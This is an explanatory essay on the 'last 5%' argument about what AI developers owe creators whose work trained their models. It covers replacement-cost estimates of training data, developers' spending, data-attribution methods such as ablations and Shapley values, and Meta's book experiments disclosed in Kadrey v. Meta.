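# What AI developers owe the people whose work trained their models: the "last 5%" argument

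## What goes into a model, who is paid, and what the "last 5%" argument says

Generative AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, images and code using patterns learned from enormous collections of human work. Developers, the companies and laboratories that train these models, took most of that work from the public internet and did not pay most of its creators. A creator here is anyone whose writing, pictures, music or code is in the training data, whether or not they own the rights to it.

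The "last 5%" argument is roughly that creators supplied nearly everything that went into a model and the developer added only the final few percent, so the developer cannot fairly keep all the proceeds. The 5 percent figure is illustrative. It has no single known source, and nobody has measured it. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what to measure.

### From collected text to a paid product

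Building a language model starts with collecting text. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), developers commonly download web pages with automated programs called crawlers, or use ready-made archives such as Common Crawl, a free repository of more than 250 billion pages. Developers call such material "publicly available", which may mean only that it is on the internet. Much of it is still under copyright, the exclusive right to copy and sell a work for a limited time, and using it may require a licence, the owner's permission on stated terms. The Pile, a widely used dataset, contained both Wikipedia, whose text is often free to reuse under an open licence, and 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

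Recent models draw on similar sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources including Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler, partners and users. (A token is the unit a model processes, about three quarters of an English word on average.) Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size range and also mentions GitHub (a site where programmers share code), commercially licensed data, and physical texts that Anthropic acquired.

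European Union law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries give little detail. The Dublin research group AIAL graded 38 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. A blogger usually can't tell from a summary whether the developer used their blog.

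Little of the money spent on a model goes to authors at this point. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) write in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers have gathered most training data at virtually no cost. Kandpal and Raffel know of no payment to the people who wrote the web text. When developers have paid for data, they have mostly bought licences from owners of large collections, such as publishers and social media platforms.

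Salaried engineers then clean the collected data. They remove duplicates, error messages and stray "next" buttons, and they may sample favoured sources such as Wikipedia more often than their size would warrant. According to the Copyright Office, cleaning sometimes also removes the name of a work's author or owner. This makes it harder to pay them later.

The next stage is pretraining, which starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. Given the words "There are few", the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares these probabilities with the real text, which in one chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* continues with "people", and adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes slightly more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens, until the network also predicts unfamiliar text well. At this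 stage, developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers. Jane Austen's novel is out of copyright, but a living novelist's writing is used in the same way, usually without any payment to the novelist.

Post-training turns this predictor of text into something people can use. Staff or contractors write examples of good answers, and reviewers rate the model's attempts. In reinforcement learning, the training program then adjusts the weights to make highly scored answers more likely. Anthropic describes reviewers judging several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers do pay for this work, sometimes a lot. Fortune (2024) reported that companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to label data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had "experienced professionals" create examples of real-world office work.

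Developers also train on conversations with their own users, subject to privacy settings, and on synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce some of the data for GPT-6 Astra. Those models had learned from human writing, so GPT-6 Astra is partly based on people's work indirectly, through text that doesn't name the original writers.

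The training stages use very different amounts of data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of models with published training details, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion in post-training. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 97 percent of the tokens, and post-training for less than 1 percent.

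Token counts like these cannot support the "last 5%" figure because they measure how much text there was, not how useful it was. The line between stages also doesn't separate creators from developers. Outside experts write some of the post-training material, and the developer's largest contributions, computing and research, contain no tokens. Researchers also disagree about what each stage adds. The Copyright Office attributes many of a model's sophisticated abilities to pretraining, but it also cites work that calls it an oversimplification to treat post-training as a matter of style and format.

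Finally, the developer turns the model into a product by adding an interface, filters against objectionable output and often a search tool that fetches current articles while it answers. Customers pay the developer. Fetching an article to answer a question uses creators' work in a different way from training, and some of the publishers' deals cover displaying their content as well as access to archives.

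### Kinds of creator

The argument fits some creators better than others. A professional novelist or photographer makes work to sell, and a model that produces passable substitutes may compete with it. The rightholder, the person or firm that owns the copyright, is often the publisher rather than the novelist.

A news publisher is in a stronger position because it generally owns what its staff write and can bargain. Axios' *What does AI owe YOU?* mentions that News Corp and Axios both have deals with OpenAI. The reporters have already been paid their wages, and whether they get any of the money from these deals depends on their employer.

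Open-source programmers publish code under licences that let anyone use it, often on conditions such as crediting the author, but many of them did so before anyone was training commercial models on code. Kandpal and Raffel note that permissive licences arguably lessen the obligation to pay. Creative Commons, whose free licences are widely used, faces a similar dispute. Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, recounts that some people who had shared their work this way were disappointed when the organisation said its licences do not impose a blanket ban on AI training.

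Wikipedia's volunteer editors also gave their work away, and it can be hard to tell who wrote a given paragraph in an article with many authors. The site regularly releases copies of its full text for download.

Forum posters are the clearest case of people whose writing earns money for someone else. They answer strangers' questions for free, on platforms whose terms typically grant the platform broad rights to reuse the answers. According to Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Reddit had taken $203 million in data licences by early 2024 and passed on none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts. The same researchers collected 73 publicly known data deals and found only six that mentioned any share of revenue for the people who made the material. Since 57 of the 73 disclosed no sum, some of the private terms may be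 more generous than this count suggests. Still, the publicly known payments go mostly to whoever holds a large collection.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about what developers owe are often answering different questions. One is what the law requires. In the United States, that depends largely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission. Courts apply it by weighing four factors. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) counts more than 100 copyright cases against AI companies, most of them involving fair use, and courts have begun to decide them. Kupferschmid heads the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright holders.

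Fairness may require more than the law does, or less. In *Your Words Trained the Machine. Where's Your Cut?*, Kenney Jacob contrasts a novelist, whose claim is rooted in copyright law, with someone who left a helpful answer on a forum, whose claim is closer to a moral one. The forum poster could lose in court and still have reason to complain, while a rightholder could win even though someone else did the writing.

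Another question is which policy would work best for everyone affected, including readers, future writers and the public as well as the two parties. President Trump, quoted by Axios, has said that AI companies cannot be expected to negotiate a contract for everything a model reads, and that trying would give China the lead. If he is right, that is a reason not to make developers pay each creator, but it does not show that they owe nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among those who would rather spread the wealth later, if AI creates enough of it, perhaps through taxes or a guaranteed income. Such a scheme would presumably also pay people who contributed no training data, so it would need a justification other than contribution.

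### The argument in five steps

The "last 5%" argument belongs to the second question, the one about fairness. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Creators bore most of the cost of a model's inputs.
2. A share of the inputs is a share of the value.
3. Whoever made a share of the value has a claim to a similar share of the return.
4. Nothing cancels the claim.
5. So developers owe creators.

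The main evidence for step 1, which is about cost, is Kandpal and Raffel's estimate that the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. "What it would cost to write the training data again" covers that estimate, and "What developers pay for, and models built without unlicensed work" covers the developers' costs.

Step 2 goes from a claim about cost to a claim about value. These are different, because an input can be expensive to make and add very little. "How much a model gains from one work and from all of them" covers the experiments that bear on this step. "Can value made by many people be divided into shares?" discusses a more basic doubt, whether something that needed every contributor has shares at all.

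Steps 3 and 4 are moral claims, and "Does benefiting from someone's work create a debt?" discusses both. Things that might cancel a claim include a free licence, an earlier payment, the creator having given the work away, and a legal right to copy. "What copyright courts have decided about training" is relevant to the last of these.

The conclusion in step 5 is vaguer than the slogan, because developers could owe creators something without owing them anything close to 95 percent. The steps also do not settle who should receive the money. "What contributions have been worth in judgments, settlements and licences" gives the sums that have been paid, and "Proposals to pay creators and what they would change" covers ways of paying creators.

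The "last 5%" can also mean the final stretch of expert data, which developers buy, while they took the rest for free. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra fits this reading fairly well, since OpenAI commissions work from professionals but says it does not pursue partnerships solely to get data that is already public. This complaint is about unequal treatment, and it does not need step 2, because nobody has to work out what fraction of the model's value came from whom. Developers can reply that the professional's examples would not exist unless somebody paid for them, whereas the forum answer was already there. That explains the difference in price but may not justify it, since the forum answer took work too.

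Developers and their defenders also argue against the first reading. They say that developers paid for the computing and research needed to turn the collected text into a model, and that copying a novel takes nothing away from its author, who can still sell it. They add that any one work is such a small part of the whole that the model would be much the same without it. Kandpal and Raffel favour payment but set out further objections. One is that training makes something new out of the material, much as a person learns from free resources without owing their authors a fee. Another is that compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train models. Jacob accepts the arithmetic about small shares, since one person's cut might be worth a fraction of a penny and cost more than that to calculate. But Jacob denies that this frees developers from the debt, because a debt too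 small to pay to each person may still be a large one to all of them together.

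## What it would cost to write the training data again

Step 1 of the argument is that creators bore most of the cost of a model's inputs. Nobody kept accounts of what it cost to write the internet, so researchers can't check this directly. They can estimate replacement cost, the price of having an equally useful dataset made again from scratch. Insurers value a house similarly, by what it would cost to rebuild.

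### Kandpal and Raffel's estimate

Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. They then compared the wage bill with the cost of training the model.

This comparison gives the general range of 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000, well above the general range, for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek was famous for training cheaply, and halving the cost of training doubles the ratio even though creators have done no more work.

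Kandpal and Raffel also tried their method on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They got an estimate of $85,560, but the encyclopaedia's recorded production cost was $32 million, about 370 times as much. At the method's rate of about a fifth of a cent a word, $85,560 pays for about 40 million words, so the real cost was around 80 cents a word. Some of the gap is presumably editing, checking and illustration. The rest probably comes from treating writing as typing, which implies that an 80,000-word novel takes 44 hours to write and costs $171.

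Kandpal and Raffel assumed a low wage and a fast writing speed so that the true cost would probably exceed their figure. The *Britannica* result suggests that the cost of careful reference writing is far above their estimate. It is weaker evidence about forum posts, which people often write roughly as fast as they can type.

### Working out the 5 percent

At 30 words a minute, a person writes 1,800 words in an hour. At $3.85 an hour, that comes to about $2.14 per thousand words. If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, or about 22.5 trillion words, writing them again would cost about $48 billion and take 12.5 billion hours, a year's full-time work for some six million people. If the developer itself spent $2.5 billion, the total would be about $50.6 billion, of which the developer supplied 5 percent.

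The corpus and the spending here are hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens for the models described earlier. If the corpus had exactly 10 trillion tokens, writing it again would cost $16 billion, and the same developer's share would be between 13 and 14 percent.

If the data cost *r* times what the developer spent, the developer's share of the total is 1/(1 + *r*). A 5 percent share therefore corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1. Kandpal and Raffel's ratios convert to shares as follows.

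| Data cost as a multiple of training cost | Developer's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 10 (low end of the general range) | 9.1% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 300 (GPT-4) | 0.33% |
| 1,000 (high end of the general range) | 0.10% |
| 6,000 (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.017% |

Over most of this range, the developer's share is well below 5 percent. The ratio for GPT-4, taken at face value, implies a share of about a third of a percent.

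### Development spending in 2026

These ratios compare the cost of the data with the cost of training a model, but developers spend much more than that to develop one. Before the final training run, they pay for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024, or some $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was about 23 percent at MiniMax and about 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

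It seems fair to count the experiments, since the engineers needed them to design the final run. If final runs are a tenth of the total, a ratio of 300 falls to 30, and the developer's share rises from a third of a percent to about 3 percent. The general range of 10 to 1,000 becomes 1 to 100, and at a ratio of 1 the developer has supplied half. This correction is rough because it applies one company's proportions in one year to every developer. It also leaves out researchers' salaries, which would raise the developer's share further.

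Spending has also grown a great deal since 2024. Anthropic's figures are the most useful because the company had to open its accounts to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If research and development took two-thirds, Anthropic was spending on it at a rate of about $12 billion a year.

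AI developers' spending on computing has risen since. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Each of these figures compares with the hypothetical $48 billion corpus as follows:

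| Developer's spending | Amount per year | Data cost as a multiple | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical developer | $2.5 billion | 19 | 5% |
| Anthropic, training models, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 12 | 8% |
| Anthropic, R&D computing at the pace of early 2026 (assuming two-thirds of the bill) | $12 billion | 4 | 20% |
| Anthropic, all computing at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | 1.2 | 45% |
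| OpenAI, all computing, 2026 | $50 billion | just under 1 | 51% |

The last two rows overstate what developers spend on making a model, because they include the computers that answer customers' questions, which are a cost of running the product. The $12 billion row is a better guide to what a leading developer now spends on development. In that row, the data costs four times as much as the development, which is below the bottom of Kandpal and Raffel's range.

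The range still holds on their narrower measure. If final runs accounted for 10 to 23 percent of the $12 billion, they cost $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, and the ratio is between 17 and 40.

This may not last long. Josh You finds that Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If research and development kept its share of Anthropic's computing spending, another year of that growth would bring the research and development portion up to the full $48 billion. The amount of text people write doesn't grow fourfold a year. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes researchers as facing a "data wall" at around 15 trillion tokens of public internet text.

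MiniMax, a small developer, spent $141 million on research and development computing over a year, according to Denain and Wu. If it had trained on the hypothetical corpus, the data would have cost about 340 times as much, and MiniMax's share of the total would be 0.3 percent. The same writing would therefore account for 80 percent of the cost of one company's models and 99.7 percent of another's. If shares of cost determined what developers owe, a thrifty small company would owe a larger fraction of its income than a giant would, which is an odd result for an argument about fairness.

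### Whether developers could pay

Kandpal and Raffel also compare their estimates with the revenue of ten companies that build language models, and conclude that paying for the data would be "a significant financial liability". That comparison can change quickly, as it did for Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala) puts the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. At that rate, the hypothetical $48 billion would have taken more than ten years of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $17 billion for the third quarter. At the third quarter's rate, $48 billion is eight and a half months of revenue.

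Most of that income already goes to operating expenses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss. Excluding pay in shares and some charitable charges, it made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent. At that rate, it would need nearly five years to cover the bill.

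But Anthropic does not pay for its computers out of profits either. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit, about three times what it would cost to write the corpus again. It has also promised to spend about $895 billion, more than 18 times that cost, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, though this sum covers many years and includes serving customers.

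The liability is still significant, as Kandpal and Raffel found, but Anthropic, one of the richest developers, could now pay it if it had to. MiniMax could not, and Anthropic could only because the estimate assumes a very low wage. At 80 cents a word, the actual rate for the *Britannica*, the same corpus would cost $18 trillion, which no company could pay.

### The same text, charged to every developer

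Kandpal and Raffel count the full cost of writing the training data separately for each of the 64 models. But Wikipedia's editors wrote it only once, and nearly every developer has used it. Text is non-rival, meaning that many producers can use it at the same time without using it up. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that data differs from labour in this way.

The developers' share of the total depends greatly on whether the cost of writing the corpus is counted once for each developer or once for all of them. Suppose that 20 developers each spent $2.5 billion and all trained on the same $48 billion corpus. Each developer taken alone supplied 5 percent of the combined cost of its own work and the corpus. Together they spent $50 billion, which is 51 percent of the total if the writing is counted once. Readers, schools and search engines have also used the text, so on this way of counting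 they might carry part of its cost too.

A defender of the argument can answer that each developer needed all the text, not a twentieth of it. A software company doesn't divide its price by its number of customers, and a popular song earns more than an unpopular one that took as long to write. This is a reasonable view of what people may charge for something many others use, but it is no longer a claim about cost. The writers bore the cost once, so if all 20 developers paid it in full, the writers would receive 20 times what the work cost. That might be fair, but step 1 doesn't establish that.

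### Work that someone already paid for

A lot of training text was written for money. Newspapers paid reporters, universities paid researchers, and readers bought novels. Other people wrote for free, to help a stranger or win an argument. The cost of writing it all is sunk, meaning that no present decision can recover it. Nobody has to hire six million typists to produce the text again, because it already exists.

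That is a good reason to doubt that $48 billion is the right price, but a weaker reason to think the price is zero. Developers' spending is also sunk once the model exists, yet they still charge customers more than the cost of the electricity for each answer. If past costs don't entitle creators to a return, they don't entitle developers to one either. Earlier payments to creators may also have covered only an earlier use. For example, a photographer who has sold a picture to a magazine can often charge an advertiser to use it later, depending on the contract.

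The objection is stronger against the wording of step 1. If a newspaper's subscribers and advertisers covered a reporter's wages, they, not the reporter, bore the cost of the article. Step 1 is literally true of someone who spent an evening answering questions on a forum unpaid. It is partly true of a novelist whose advance covered a few months of work on a three-year book. It is mostly false of salaried writers, although they did the work. An argument based on effort instead of expense would avoid this problem, and may be closer to what people mean when they say that creators supplied the other 95 percent.

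### Words that nobody would order again

The method assigns every word the same price. A spam page costs as much per thousand words as a textbook, and a press release that appears on 50 websites costs 50 times as much as one that appears once, unless the developer has removed the duplicates. Token counts can also inflate the estimate, because developers train models on favoured sources several times, while a writer has to write them only once. A developer that had to commission its data would not order any of these extra words.

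If three-quarters of the hypothetical corpus were material of this sort, the cost would fall from $48 billion to $12 billion, which is about what Anthropic seems to have been spending each year on research and development computing.

Kandpal and Raffel's reply about wages and speed is strong here, because the remaining quarter is the better writing and a fifth of a cent per word is much too little for it. At ten times that rate, or about 2 cents a word, the smaller corpus would cost $120 billion. The *Britannica* paid forty times that higher rate. The two errors shift the estimate in opposite directions, and underpricing looks like the larger one for the text developers would most want to keep.

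The reply doesn't address the objection about many developers. A higher wage raises the total but doesn't determine how much of it any one developer should pay.

### Cheaper substitutes

A developer that lost its data would need a dataset that trained an equally good model, not the same text. If it could get one for $5 billion, it would not pay $48 billion, so the cheapest adequate substitute puts a ceiling on replacement cost. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe free public collections, such as Common Crawl, as substitutes that hold down the prices private sellers can charge. They also say that developers can partly replace human data by spending more on computing to generate synthetic text, but not fully, because real data is better at covering unusual cases and new fields. The section "What developers pay for, and models built without unlicensed work" discusses how much such substitutes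 can replace.

Using Common Crawl in this way is somewhat circular. It is cheap because nobody paid the people who wrote the pages, so its price cannot show that their work was cheap to produce. Synthetic text has a similar problem because it depends indirectly on human writing. The ceiling measures what a developer would have to pay today. To measure what the writing is worth when everybody gets paid, we would need a substitute whose own creators had been paid or had freely agreed to its use.

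Developers' work has cheaper substitutes too. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. One way is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

This matters because the 19-to-1 comparison sets the cost of writing the text again against what the developer actually spent, including on failed experiments. Using replacement cost on both sides would be consistent, but it would also shrink the developer's side, perhaps by a lot. Using actual cost on both sides would be consistent too, but apart from rare cases like the *Britannica*, nobody knows what the writing actually cost.

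### Cost is not value

Even a perfect estimate of cost would not establish step 2, because the cost of producing text does not determine how much it improves a model. Paying people to type 22.5 trillion words at random, at the same wage and speed, would also cost $48 billion, but a model trained on the result would be useless. A few thousand well-chosen examples might cost very little and improve a model noticeably.

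Oderinwale and Kazlauskas use a production function, *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*, *D*, *A*), in which output *Y* depends on capital *K* (including computers), labour *L*, data *D* and technology *A*. Kandpal and Raffel estimate the cost of *D*. How much *Y* would fall if some of the data were missing depends on *f*, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas do not estimate because companies do not publish the figures needed to do so.

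One could object that people usually earn wages for their hours, not for the measured effect of each hour. A cleaner's pay does not depend on how much profit a clean office brings in. Kandpal and Raffel's case for payment fits this view fairly well, since they start from labour and a minimum wage. But it supports a bill for time worked, which a developer could settle with a single payment. The "last 5%" argument is for a share of the return, and justifying that share requires evidence of how much the data adds to the model.

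## How much a model gains from one work and from all of them

A developer can measure how much a work adds to a model by retraining the model without that work and seeing how much worse it performs. The difference is the work's marginal value, which doesn't depend on what the work cost to make. Step 2 of the argument, which treats a share of the inputs as a share of the value, needs this kind of evidence.

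Engineers usually measure "worse" by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, or by comparing loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Neither measures money. A model that answers 1 percent more questions correctly might attract no new customers, or it might take most of a rival's. Even a perfect measurement of performance would leave step 2 incomplete, because the argument is for sharing the return.

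### Removing a work and training again

In an ablation, engineers train one model on the full data and another on the same data with some part removed or replaced. They test both models on the same benchmark and subtract one score from the other. When they remove a single work, the difference is a leave-one-out score.

This is the most direct method and also the most expensive. Scoring a million works one at a time would take a million and one training runs, which at $1 million a run would cost about $1 trillion. Engineers therefore test large groups of works, often on small models, and hope that the results carry over to bigger ones. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), by Barr and Dixit of Business Insider, mentions an engineer at Meta who did more than 100 ablations while working on Llama 4 and earlier models. (Llama is Meta's family of language models.)

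Chance also affects the scores. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the texts in random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. The effect of one work is normally much smaller than this difference.

Leave-one-out scores are misleading when works overlap. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency report, and the report lets a model answer six more questions. Each copy scores zero because removing it leaves the other in the training data. The two scores therefore add up to zero, even though the model could not answer those six questions if both copies were removed.

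### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate a leave-one-out score from a model that has already been trained. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much one observation changed an estimate, and researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017. They take a trained model, a training text and a test answer, and estimate how much the model's loss on the answer would change if the text had been left out of training.

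The calculation uses gradients. A text's gradient is a list with one entry for every weight in the model, and each entry gives the change in loss on that text if the weight moved slightly. When a training text and a test answer have similar gradients, adjusting the weights to suit one also suits the other. For a model trained on *n* texts, the estimated rise in loss from removing one of them is

(1/*n*) × *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(train)

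The two *g*'s are the gradients, and *H* is the Hessian, which measures how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. A positive result means the text helped.

For a model with 8 billion weights, each gradient has 8 billion entries and the Hessian has 64 quintillion, far too many to store. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by compressing each gradient into a much shorter list. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a dataset of 1 billion tokens, their method processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as an earlier one. However, that dataset is only a ten-thousandth the size of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

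The results are also approximate. The formula assumes that training has found the best possible weights and that removing a text would change them only a little. The first assumption is rarely true of a large network, and the second fails when a whole library is removed. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested the second assumption in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They found that the estimated effects of groups correlated well with the real ones but were often far off in size. A correct ranking is enough for an engineer choosing which data to drop, but not for calculating payments, which depend on the sizes.

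### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what several parties produce together. The parties join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount it adds to the total when it joins. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. In the example of the agency report, whichever newspaper joins first gets credit for six answers and the other gets none, so each has a Shapley value of three.

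Unlike leave-one-out scores, Shapley values always add up to the total. Parties that contribute equally receive equal amounts, and a party that never adds anything receives nothing. Shapley proved that no other rule has these properties and also gives each party the sum of its separate shares when two joint projects are combined into one. Many researchers therefore regard Shapley values as the natural way to divide a joint gain, though whether anybody deserves such a share is a moral question that can't be settled mathematically.

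Ghorbani and Zou applied the rule to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019). The parties are training examples, and the total is the model's score on a test. An exact calculation needs a score for every possible combination of examples, and even 20 examples have 1,048,576 combinations, so they used random samples. Their program shuffles the examples, adds them one by one, retrains the model each time and records the change in its score. Once the score is close to what the full dataset achieves, the program reshuffles the examples and starts again. It then averages each example's recorded changes across the shuffles.

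This worked for small models, where it was good at finding mislabelled and corrupted examples. For a large language model, even one shuffle would take too many training runs to be feasible. Sampling also adds noise, which is usually larger than the change in score from an example added late.

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), Wang, Mittal and colleagues introduced a way to score texts without retraining the model. A training program adjusts the weights after each small batch of texts, and every text in the batch accounts for part of the adjustment. Their method estimates how much each part lowered the loss on a chosen test text, then adds up these amounts over the whole run. Its fastest version adds almost no computation to training, which made it usable in pretraining. However, the scores describe only that run. A text may score higher if it comes up early, when the model has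 learned little, than if it comes up later.

None of this can measure how much each work contributes to a commercial chatbot. Data attribution means tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) describe it as "still largely unsolved". Matching words can sometimes trace a fact to its source, but they note that it can't trace a writer's style. Outsiders also can't test a commercial model's training data when the developer doesn't disclose it. A chatbot that fetches an article can cite it, but the citation doesn't show which training texts enabled the model to read it.

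### Meta's tests on books

Developers rarely publish their ablations. Some of Meta's became public through *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued the company for training Llama on copies of their books from unauthorised online libraries (U.S. Copyright Office, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025).

Meta argued that any single book was worth almost nothing as training data. According to Vanity Fair, an expert witness for the company said that including one book in pretraining changed results on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent, an effect "no different from noise". Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, discusses this figure in *One book is worth "0.06%" benchmark points to AI* (2025). In Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), its lawyers cite their expert Dr. Ungar as saying that an individual book makes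 an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution", and they argue that no one would form a market in something worth so little.

The same lawyers defended copying whole books by arguing that taking less than the full work would have made Llama less useful. But if leaving out an entire novel makes no difference, it is hard to see how leaving out half of it could make Llama less useful. The two arguments are compatible only if the argument for copying whole books is about books in general.

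Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, criticised how people used the 0.06 percent figure. According to Vincent, Beyer said that interpreting it requires knowing the model's size, the length of training, the exact benchmark and, especially, how much scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation between runs were half a percentage point, for example, an engineer would have to train roughly 550 models with the book and 550 without it to distinguish an effect of 0.06 points from chance. If Meta's expert compared only a few runs, the comparison could show that the effect was small, but not that it was zero.

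Meta's staff were interested in books as a group, according to internal documents that the authors' lawyers quote in their *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). In 2022 Meta downloaded more than two million books, mostly fiction, from an unauthorised library called LibGen. It planned to measure how performance changed with the amount of data and "use that to decide which licenses to buy". The result that December was disappointing, and one document describes the upside as "negligible" and the legal limitations as significant. Meta did not train any Llama model on that copy.

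A few months later the company reversed its decision. It downloaded LibGen again in 2023 and a larger collection, Anna's Archive, in 2024. The lawyers also cite a 100-page record of tests on such data, running almost continuously from March 2024 to February 2025. The lawyers have an interest in making books look valuable, but the documents are Meta's, and the "negligible" result does little to help their case.

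Some later tests were more favourable to books. Barr and Dixit describe two experiments in which Meta replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, performance rose by 4.5 percent with a mixture of fiction, science and technology books and by 6 percent with fiction alone. Gains on SIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, reached 5.5 percent. Barr and Dixit equate a 5 percent gain with almost 800 of BoolQ's 15,942 questions, which is correct if the reported gains are in percentage points.

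Because the books replaced other text, the experiments measure how much better they were than what Meta removed, not how good a model would be with no books and nothing in their place. Oddly, fiction alone did better than fiction with science books added. The science books may have displaced something more useful, or the 1.5-point difference may be noise.

Vincent told Business Insider that only a model trained on Tolkien's books could reliably answer one BoolQ question, about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. This seems doubtful, because fans have written about Tolkien's elves at great length online and BoolQ normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question. The books more likely improved Llama's general ability to follow a passage of prose, which no particular author could claim credit for.

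These benchmarks may also fail to measure what developers want from novels. The authors' lawyers say that Meta employees routinely gave "creativity" as a reason for seeking fiction, and that Meta prepared post-training data to imitate the style of the novelist Junot Díaz, one of the plaintiffs. A yes-or-no test like BoolQ would hardly measure creativity or stylistic imitation, so a book could add nothing measurable to the score and still help to make a product that competes with the book's author.

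The evidence about single books is compatible with the evidence about large groups. Suppose two million books raised a score by 6 points and shared the credit equally. Each would account for 0.000003 points, which is 20,000 times less than the 0.06 that Meta's expert gave as an upper limit. An engineer could easily detect the combined effect of the books even though no feasible experiment could detect the effect of one. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, the judge in the case took it as given that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its data.

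### Zuckerberg's claim about individual creators

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made the argument about single works publicly before the filings came out. In a 2024 interview with The Verge, he said that individual creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content". He added that if they objected to training, Meta might leave their work out and lose very little. Meta had already responded to demands from news publishers in Canada by removing news from its platforms.

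Vincent replied in a 2024 newsletter and conceded much of the claim. The average leave-one-out score of one person's work is probably close to zero, so a cheque based on it would be small. Calculating such cheques badly might even increase inequality, with most people getting 50 cents and a few getting a windfall. But Vincent argued that Zuckerberg was assuming creators could never coordinate. Meta can ignore one blogger who withdraws, but if everyone withdrew, model production would more or less stop.

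The authors' lawyers in *Kadrey* similarly replied that the low marginal value of one book is irrelevant because publishers can license many books together. Meta answered that even a large publisher's catalogue is small compared with what a model needs, and that making tens of thousands of such agreements would cost more than they are worth. The cost of reaching these deals is a serious practical objection to licensing, but it doesn't show that the works are of no use once Meta has them.

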